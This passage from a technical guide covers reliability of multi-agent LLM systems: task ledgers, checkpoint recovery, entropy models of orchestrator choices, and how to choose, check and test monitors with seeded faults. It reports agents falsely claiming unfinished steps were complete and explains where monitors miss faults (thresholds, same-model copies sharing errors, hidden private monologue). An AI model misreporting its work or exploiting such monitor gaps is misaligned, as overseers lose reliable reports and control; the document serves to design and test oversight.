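Newer designs keep the record outside the model's context and have ordinary software check it. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has fields for each task's identifier, description, owner and status. Automated checks make sure that every pending task has an owner and every blocked task is traceable. These checks would catch a forgotten task, but the false row for plants 4 to 6 would pass because all four fields are filled in, with B as the owner and "finished" as the status. The ledger needs a fifth field that links each finished task to its stored result.

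Cognizant's *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a system that coordinates the 20 steps of preparing an aircraft for its next flight. The top-level agent originally handed the whole procedure to one other agent, which often stopped after the first successful step and reported all 20 complete. Cognizant's engineers then had the top-level agent manage the 20 steps itself, stored the state outside the conversation, and added a gate after each critical action. A gate might require a tool's result to contain the word "connected" before the next step can begin.

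The tutorial gives no failure rates before or after the change, and it warns that stored state can still become stale and that an agent can misread or overwrite it. A gate also depends on the accuracy of the result it reads. If a tool returns "connected" when a cable is loose, the ledger will again be wrong.

### Restoring a run in five steps

Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint at 10:35, just after A had reported. B crashed at 10:36, and a faulty summary led the orchestrator to mark B's part as finished at 10:38. C and D reported a few minutes later. The comparison finds the false entry at 10:43, and recovery then proceeds in this order:

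1. **Stop new assignments.** Otherwise the orchestrator may start more work on the basis of the false ledger while someone is repairing it.
2. **Deal with workers still running.** A worker that is only reading can finish, and the harness stores its report. The harness cancels one that is about to change something, unless stopping halfway would do more harm, and refuses any further changes from cancelled workers.
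3. **Restore a checkpoint.** The right one is the latest whose ledger agrees with the stored results, here the one from 10:35.
4. **Reconcile actions already taken.** The harness compares the restored ledger with everything that happened after 10:35, including reports, file changes and messages to outside services.
5. **Resume.** The harness repeats the comparison, and the orchestrator then assigns whatever is still open.

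The ledger changes as follows:

| Part | Checkpoint from 10:35 | After reconciliation | After resuming |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plants 1–3 | Finished, 300 | Finished, 300 | Finished, 300 |
| Plants 4–6 | Assigned to B | Open, B crashed | Finished, 300 |
| Plants 7–9 | Assigned to C | Finished, 300 | Finished, 300 |
| Plants 10–12 | Assigned to D | Finished, 500 | Finished, 500 |
| Total (tonnes) | 300 | 1,100 | 1,400 |

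Reconciliation means that C and D don't have to redo their parts. The total is still briefly 1,100 tonnes, but an open row now shows that it is incomplete.

The checkpoint has to restore the orchestrator's context as well as the ledger, since retrying with the faulty summary still in the context would probably repeat the error. But going back to 10:35 also erases the information that B crashed. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. In the plant job, that memory would contain the cause of B's crash, so the orchestrator could avoid giving the new worker the same problem.

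Frameworks differ in what they repeat after restoring a checkpoint. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examined 12 agent systems, LangGraph keeps the state from before the checkpoint and reruns all later steps, including model and tool calls. CrewAI can resume without repeating tasks that the checkpoint records as completed. This saves work, but if someone restored a checkpoint from 10:40 by mistake, CrewAI's rule would skip plants 4 to 6 because the ledger already listed them as finished. LangGraph's rule, on the other hand, can repeat an action that should happen only once.

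### When it is safe to repeat a step

Repeating a step is safe only if the step is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A new worker can read the files for plants 4 to 6 again without changing anything. The orchestrator can also enter "300 tonnes" twice in the row for those plants, and the row will still contain 300. But if it adds 300 to a running total twice, the total will be 300 tonnes too high, so it is safer to calculate the total from the rows each time.

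Payments need more care because an agent may repeat them after a restart. A bank can recognise a repeated payment if both requests carry the same reference number, but *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a language model may write a different reference after restarting, so the bank accepts the repeat as a new payment. The harness can prevent this by creating the reference itself and saving it before sending the request. The paper also collects reports of repeated or otherwise faulty tool actions from 12 agent frameworks.

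Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened, for example when the connection fails before a bank confirms a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blind retries with reconciliation. A blind retry creates a duplicate payment if the first one went through, while reconciliation marks the payment as uncertain until the bank's records show what happened. The ledger therefore needs a status for "unknown" as well as "finished" and "failed".

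*ACRFence* keeps a log of irreversible actions. When a restored run reaches one of them again, the software either returns the recorded result or treats the run as a new branch. Another approach records an action that would compensate for each change, such as a refund for a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that both approaches have gaps. The log works only if someone has identified which actions are irreversible. Compensation requires a suitable action that succeeds, and no action fully compensates for an email that someone has already read.

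Restoring old state can also restore old permissions. *ACRFence* cites a case in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Permissions therefore have to come from the current records, not from the checkpoint. Researchers have paid little attention to these dangers. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state.

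### An entropy model of the orchestrator's choices

Even with a correct ledger, the orchestrator's context grows as the run goes on. Zhu and colleagues tried to model how this affects its choice of the next worker. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, where *pᵢ* is the probability of choosing worker *i*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose plants 4 to 6 need a worker again, and the orchestrator chooses A with a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D with 0.1 each:

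H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 1.36 bits

If the orchestrator were certain to choose A, the entropy would be 0. If all four workers were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four workers. Entropy doesn't measure how good the choice is. High entropy is fine here because the four workers are identical, and entropy can be low when an orchestrator almost always chooses an unsuitable worker.

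The model describes how entropy changes with the number of steps, *t*:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

| Term | Effect on the curve | Zhu and colleagues' interpretation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A | Size of the initial swings | Difficulty or ambiguity of the task |
| γ | How fast the swings die down | How efficiently the orchestrator settles on a solution |
| ω | How fast the curve swings | How quickly it switches between approaches |
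| φ | Where in a swing the curve starts | Effect of the user's wording |
| β | How fast entropy grows over the run | Sensitivity to the accumulating context |
| H₀ | Constant level | Randomness inherent in the model |

The swings come from an analogy with a weight on a spring, which overshoots its resting point before it settles. The logarithm comes from an analogy with diffusion, in which noise gradually spreads out a cloud of particles.

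Zhu and colleagues fitted the equation to six orchestrators, each directing seven workers. They drew the tasks from a set of 679, each with simulated tool results and a checkable answer for every intermediate step. The fitted β ranged from 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1. By step 6, the context term alone adds β × ln 7, or about 1.7 bits for Claude and 2.7 bits for DeepSeek. The maximum for seven workers is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

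### How much the fit shows

The curves fit the data closely, but the equation has six adjustable constants and the main fits cover only six steps. A curve that flexible can often pass close to six points whatever produced them. The equation may describe the early part of a run, but it can't hold indefinitely, because its logarithm grows without limit and entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits. DeepSeek's context term alone would pass that maximum at step 7.

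A further test over 12 steps is stronger evidence. Entropy and the success rate of each step had a correlation of −0.73, so steps with more spread-out choices tended to go worse. But if choices spread out and errors build up over a run, the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. In another test, β fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when the researchers replaced the workers' results with correct ones, which suggests that errors in the reports account for some of the growth. But β also fell, to 0.32, when they deliberately added errors, and this is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of β.

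The biggest doubt is about the probabilities, which Zhu and colleagues define as the orchestrator's own. The distributions they report are instead counts of how often orchestrators called each worker, pooled across all the models tested. At step 1, two workers received 67.7% and 30.0% of the calls. By step 6, the calls were spread much more evenly, and three of the workers received 21.6%, 20.0% and 17.6%.

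The entropy of such counts can rise without any orchestrator becoming less certain. Suppose half of all tasks need a file reader at step 6 and the other half need a web browser. An orchestrator that always chooses the right tool with complete certainty still produces a 50–50 split, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

A supervisor usually has even less information, because the log of a run contains only the worker that the orchestrator chose. The supervisor can estimate the probabilities by giving the orchestrator the same saved input 20 times without sending out the assignments. If it chooses A 14 times and B, C and D twice each, the estimated probabilities are 70% for A and 10% for each of the others, which gives the 1.36 bits calculated above. This takes 20 model calls for one decision, so it suits a few important decisions better than continuous monitoring. Some model providers also return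 the probability of each word, but a model that has already chosen a worker in its reasoning will write that worker's name with near certainty, even if the choice itself was uncertain.

### Models that reason at length

Zhu and colleagues also compared how well different models did the orchestrator's job. Some models known for extensive reasoning did poorly. In the table, a task counts as solved only if every intermediate result was correct:

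| Orchestrator | Steps correct | Tasks solved |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.6% | 7.4% |

They call this the "Reasoning Trap". Their explanation is that the model's long reasoning competes for its attention with the user's request, its instructions and the workers' reports. A comparison of GPT-5 at two reasoning settings gives this some support. At the low setting, it used about 69% fewer tokens than at the high one and got 30.2% of steps right, compared with 25.1%. Switching off reasoning also helped Qwen3-Max.

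In these comparisons, less reasoning went with better results, but that doesn't establish that attention was the cause. Reasoning doesn't always hurt, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and solved the most tasks. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. A developer can still run the same comparison on a current orchestrator by changing only its reasoning setting and counting its correct intermediate results.

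## Choosing and testing the monitor

A supervisor can run the checks on assignments, worker reports, progress and state as fixed rules in the harness, as questions to a second model, or as work for a person. These monitors differ in which of the orchestrator's faults they can detect:

| Orchestrator's fault | Fixed rule | Second model | Person |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plant 12 is in no assignment | Yes, if its list of plants comes from the user's request | Usually, though it may miscount a long list | Yes, if they compare the two lists |
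| C's assignment doesn't give the year | Only if someone thought to require a year | Often | Often |
| "No data found" becomes 0 in the ledger | Yes, if reports carry a status for each plant | Often, if it reads the raw report | Yes, if they read the raw report |
| The orchestrator and C wait for each other | Yes, from the wait-for graph | Possibly, but a rule does it better | Only if they happen to look |
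| B's part is marked finished without a report | Yes | Only if it gets the stored reports | Only if they open the stored reports |
| The user wanted emissions after carbon credits, and the orchestrator adds up emissions before them | No | Sometimes | Best placed, because they can ask the user |

These entries are judgements based on the evidence each monitor can use. Published tests of all three monitors on the same orchestrator faults are hard to find.

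Monitors differ far more clearly in delay and cost. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system whose rule-based monitor took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task and made no model calls. In the same system, asking a model whether the final output was plausible took 3.2 seconds. The experts who labelled the Who&When logs needed about 27 minutes per log. These three figures come from different jobs, but the gaps are large enough to guide planning. A rule can run after every decision and a model can run before the important ones, while a person has time to review only the runs that the rule or the model flags.

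A monitor that can only warn depends on somebody acting on the warning. If the warning goes to the orchestrator, the orchestrator may dismiss it because of the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. A rule with a yes-or-no test, such as whether every plant has a worker, is reliable enough to hold back an assignment automatically. A second model's verdict is less certain, so a reasonable default is to let it warn about steps that someone can undo and pause the run only before a payment, an email or the final answer. A human monitor can warn or pause, but a run that pauses at midnight may have to wait until morning. The harness has to enforce every pause.

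### Self-checks and copies of the same model

Suppose the orchestrator has misread the request as covering eleven plants. Its plan, assignments and ledger all list eleven. If the harness prompts it to check that nothing is missing, it compares its work with the same list of eleven and finds no gap. A self-check can catch a slip such as a wrong sum, because the correct figures are still in the context, but it is much worse at catching a misunderstanding, because the misunderstanding affects the check as well as the work.

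Experiments in which agents review their own plans give mixed results. In the plan reviews by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 solved more tasks after it reviewed its own plans, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing. In Khurana's system, the agent that writes the plan also criticises it, and rewrites it if the criticism is serious. With the DeepSeek-3.2 model, the system answered 61% of 100 database questions with this step and 68% without it. According to Khurana, the agent's criticism focused on unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns nothing, and the rewritten plans introduced new errors. Three runs of the full system scored 60%, 60% and 64%, so chance may explain part of the gap. The questions were also easy, with one table each, and Khurana expects criticism to help more on complex tasks.

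A fresh copy of the orchestrator's model doesn't inherit the mistaken count, because it starts without the orchestrator's conversation. But it may well read an ambiguous request the same way, since copies of a model can make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same model to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

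The branch names are evidence that the agents behave similarly, but they don't show whether a copy would overlook the same orchestrator errors. The agents weren't monitoring anything, and a branch name has no right answer. Anthropic reasons that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too, but it expects more variety among agents with different backgrounds and models.

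It also matters what a same-model monitor reads. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and chose where to look, while independent agents on the same model searched sections assigned to them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group missed nine of those 21 even though it used about four times as many tokens. This suggests giving a same-model monitor the user's request and the workers' raw reports instead of the orchestrator's summary, although this experiment didn't test monitors either.

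A supervisor can measure shared errors directly. Suppose a self-check and a second model each miss 20 of 100 known faults. If their misses are independent, both should miss about 4:

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

If the second model also misses 18 of the 20 faults that got past the self-check, it has caught only 2 and is hardly worth its cost. The same comparison works for a model from another vendor, which may share fewer errors but could still share some. A rule also isn't independent if it takes its list of plants from the orchestrator's plan.

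### A rule-based monitor apart from planning and execution

Khurana's system, ADP-MA, writes and runs programs that process tables of data. Two agents share the orchestrator's job. One studies the request and the data, and the other writes the plan, creates the workers and decides what to redo after a failure. A separate monitor compares the results with fixed thresholds each time a worker finishes:

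| Measure | Warning | Critical |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | None |
| Rise in the share of empty cells | 20 points | None |
| Worker's running time | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Spending, as a share of the budget | 80% | 100% |

The monitor then issues one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. Khurana chose the thresholds using 30 development tasks and cautions that other subjects may need different ones.

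One case that shows the monitor at its best was a task to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files of hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so the worker's program took the first measurements as column names. It then merged the files on the wrong columns, which produced 260 times as many rows as it should have, and reported no error. The monitor flagged the extra rows during a trial on 100 rows, and the planning agent had the merge rewritten before the program ran on the full data. Khurana argues that no language model examining its own output would have noticed the problem, but doesn't report testing this.

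The same rules would miss most of the faults in the plant job. Leaving out plant 12 removes one of the table's twelve rows, or 8%, far below the 30% loss that triggers a warning. Assigning plant 11 twice adds 8%, and the threshold for growth is 500%. The monitor tracks data, time and money but doesn't compare the assignments with the request. ADP-MA's worker contracts could help, since they can require the output to have as many rows as the input. But the planning agent writes the contracts, so if it plans for only eleven plants, it can write a contract that allows eleven.

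Khurana tested the system on 556 tasks from four benchmarks, and it beat the published single-agent results on all four. On KramaBench, a set of scientific data tasks, its best score was 44.8%, and the best single agent scored 22.1%. But two other elaborate agent systems had reached 50.0% and 52.2%. The rival scores come from other papers, which used different models and budgets.

None of this isolates the effect of the separate monitor. The experiments that remove parts of the system switch off the plan criticism and the code revisions but never the monitor, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it. Khurana rejected a design with only a planner and an executor because it would lose independent oversight, which is reasonable but untested. The evaluation does show that such a monitor adds little overhead and can be part of a working system. To find out what the separation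 contributes, someone would have to run the same tasks with the monitor on, with it off, and with its rules given to the planning agent as instructions.

### A warning signal from hidden orchestrators

Rules about row counts and costs use an agent's output. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) instead proposes watching how an orchestrator divides its words between public speech and private deliberation.

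The study consisted of 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or nobody in charge, and its agents received either minimal instructions or a long list of ethical principles. In 180 runs, the agents lived in a simulated shared home where an automated system made increasingly coercive demands, up to choosing a member to expel into the cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60.

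Agents could speak to everyone, whisper to chosen agents or write a private monologue that only the researcher could read. The proposed warning signal is the share of an agent's actions that are private monologue. In the shared home, with the long ethical instructions, the averages were:

| Group | Agent in charge | Other agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
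| Nobody in charge | None | 6.1% |

Fukui interprets the hidden orchestrator's high figure as dissociation, a withdrawal into private processing, and suggests the signal could give early warning of problems that don't show in an agent's output. In the study's main planned comparison, groups with a hidden orchestrator also scored higher than groups with a visible leader, by about one standard deviation, on an index that combines monologue with counts of protective and sexual language.

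A simpler explanation is that the hidden orchestrator had little reason to speak publicly, whatever its internal state, because its instructions stated that the other agents could not directly see its statements. The signal's usefulness also depends on how a monitor measures it. The agent in charge wrote about four times as much monologue as the others in both kinds of group (43.7 / 11.2 ≈ 3.9 and 21.5 / 5.4 ≈ 4.0), so a monitor that used this ratio could not tell a hidden orchestrator from a visible leader.

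The study also doesn't link the signal to faulty work. Fukui found the orchestrator's high monologue share after the fact, in the shared home, whereas the planted errors were in the code review. Every group in the code review was scored as having found at least one error, so there were no failures for the signal to predict. Even that perfect score is doubtful, because Fukui counted keywords, and all 60 reviews of the clean specification also contained at least one of them. Words about the planted privacy problem appeared 28.6 times on average when the problem was there and 20.5 times when it wasn't.

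All the main results come from one model. Fukui tried Llama 3.3 70B in 26 pilot runs of the code review and dropped it when the share of runs that found an error fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds. The groups were also unlike an orchestrator with workers. The hidden agent edited the discussion at three scripted points and sent it out as a "team policy" update, but it didn't assign parts of the job or decide when the job was done. The monologue share is no basis for pausing a run until someone has tested whether it rises in runs with known faults. A supervisor whose system has a private channel could log the share and run that test.

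### More false alarms than true ones

Any monitor that can pause runs will sometimes pause sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 runs contain an orchestrator fault. The monitor catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Runs with a fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

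Of the 175 alarms, 80 are real, or about 46%. The monitor wrongly flags only 5% of sound runs, but sound runs outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so it raises more false alarms than true ones.

The alarms are still useful. If a person needs 27 minutes to read a log, reading all 2,000 would take 900 hours, while reading the 175 flagged ones would take about 79, or roughly one hour for each fault caught. Pausing every flagged run is then worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than an hour of the person's work, or two hours if the person repairs only half of the faults. Delays to the paused runs raise these thresholds.

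The share of real alarms changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| Only 20 of the 2,000 runs have a fault | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| The monitor flags 1% of sound runs | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| A second monitor with the same rates has to agree | 64 | 5 | 93% |

A better orchestrator therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the monitor stays the same. The last row applies only if the two monitors make independent errors. If the second is a copy that repeats every verdict, the numbers stay at 80 and 95. Even when their errors are independent, requiring both monitors to agree raises the number of missed faults from 20 to 36.

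### Who checks the monitor

A monitor can miss faults, block good work or crash without anyone noticing, so something has to check it. If another monitor does the checking, that monitor has to be checked too.

Adding layers soon stops paying. Suppose each new monitor independently catches 80% of the faults that remain and flags 5% of the sound runs, and any one of them can raise an alarm:

| Monitors | Faults missed | Sound runs flagged |
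| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 4 | 185 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 271 |

The third monitor catches about three more faults and adds 86 false alarms. If it tends to miss the same faults as the first two, it catches even fewer additional ones.

The chain of monitors checking monitors can reasonably stop at a check that a person can verify without trusting another monitor. A script that compares the twelve plants with the assignments is short enough to read in full, and anyone can test it on a list with a plant missing. Nobody can read a second model this way, but a supervisor can test it on runs with known faults and count how many it finds, without needing a cleverer model to judge the answers.

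Someone also has to be responsible for the thresholds and for deciding what happens after an alarm. That person should read a random sample of the unflagged runs, though sampling finds few faults on its own. In the example above, the 1,825 unflagged runs contain 20 faults, so a sample of 100 would turn up about one fault and take 45 hours to read.

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. The harness should therefore require a verdict before each important step and pause the run if none arrives. As a last protection, spending caps and narrow permissions limit the damage even when every monitor misses the fault.

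### Testing with seeded faults

Waiting for real faults is a slow way to test a monitor. If a fault occurs once in every 20 runs, a supervisor needs about 600 runs to collect 30 faults, and someone has to read all 600 to find them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, notes that many faults depend on timing or are too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Fault injection instead puts faults into test runs on purpose.

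*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses fault injection to measure how reliable multi-agent systems are. According to the summary in *OrchestraBench*, it covers 15 types of fault, eight within a single agent and seven between agents, and was tried on three systems. It inserts faults by changing an agent's prompt, its response or the routing of its messages. In the plant job, a tester could remove plant 12 from the list in the orchestrator's prompt, edit the assignment it writes to D, or hold back C's question on its way to the orchestrator. Only the edited assignment imitates a bad decision by the orchestrator. The other two changes test whether the monitor notices that the orchestrator received incomplete information.

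*Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and injects a failure only there, so the tester knows where the trouble began. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, drawn from 26 existing sets of tasks. For the plant job, a tester would replay the error-free run until the orchestrator has written D's assignment, delete plant 12 from it, and let the agents continue live.

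A test of the monitor needs faults of every kind that it is supposed to catch:

| Seeded fault | Change to the run | Caught in time if the alarm comes | Repaired if |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Part left out | Delete plant 12 from D's assignment | Before D starts | A worker reports 300 tonnes for plant 12 |
| Ambiguous assignment | Delete the year from C's assignment, with files that cover two years | Before C starts | C reports the 2025 figures |
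| Misread report | Enter 0 where C reported "no data found" | Before the orchestrator answers | The answer has the right figure or names plant 7 as missing |
| Deadlock | Hold back C's question | Before the final time limit | C gets a reply and finishes |
| Stopping too early | Replace the next action with an answer of 900 tonnes | Before the user gets the answer | The run continues to 1,400 tonnes |
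| False ledger entry | Mark B's part as finished without a report | Before the orchestrator answers | Plants 4 to 6 have a stored report |

The test also needs runs without faults as controls. The fairest control replays the same run to the same step, changes nothing and continues live. An alarm that appears in both the control and the faulty run is a reaction to something other than the fault. Some controls should look suspicious for legitimate reasons, such as a plant that really emitted nothing, a slow worker, or a part that the plan deliberately assigns twice. The monitor's input shouldn't indicate which runs contain faults.

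*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that saves matching traces of runs with and without an injected fault. The tool can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It doesn't yet support memory or coordination faults, so a tester would have to write code to inject a deadlock or a false ledger entry.

The tester then measures three things for each kind of fault. Detection is the share of seeded faults for which the monitor raises an alarm that identifies the right problem. If plant 12 is missing and the monitor reports that D is slow, the fault doesn't count as detected. Delay is the time from the fault to the alarm, along with the number of actions in between and whether any were irreversible. Repair is the share of faulty runs that end with a correct result after the alarm, with no new error introduced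 by the repair. On the controls, the tester counts false alarms and any sound runs that the monitor's intervention spoiled.

Testers should also run each seeded fault once with the monitor off, because agents repair some faults themselves, as the model in *OrchestraBench* usually did when a tool failed. Runs that would have succeeded anyway should not count in the monitor's favor. The test has to include such runs, unlike *Who&When Pro*, which contains only failed runs because its purpose is to trace failures.

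Seeded faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna found the faulty step in 64% of the seeded runs in *Who&When Pro* but only 19% of Magentic-One's real failures in Who&When. Random guessing also did better on the seeded runs (26% against 6%), so part of the gap comes from having fewer steps to choose from. A supervisor should still add every real fault found in production to the test set and treat the seeded result as an optimistic estimate.

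### How many faults to seed

Suppose the monitor catches all 30 faults in a test. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be well above zero. The chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, and the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A monitor that misses nearly one fault in ten would still catch all 30 faults in a test one time in 20. If a monitor misses one of the 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate rises to about 15%.

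The limit falls slowly as the test grows:

| Seeded faults, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
| -: | -: |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matters if the 30 faults consist of five of each kind in the table of seeded faults. The test then provides almost no evidence about any one kind, since the monitor could be missing 45% of all deadlocks. Reaching the 10% limit for each of the six kinds takes 30 different faults per kind, or 180 in all. Deleting plant 12 from the same assignment 30 times tests a rule-based monitor only once, and with a model as the monitor it shows only how consistently the model handles that case.

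The same arithmetic applies to the controls. If the monitor raises no alarm in 60 sound runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Over the 1,900 sound runs in the earlier example, that rate would produce about 93 false alarms.
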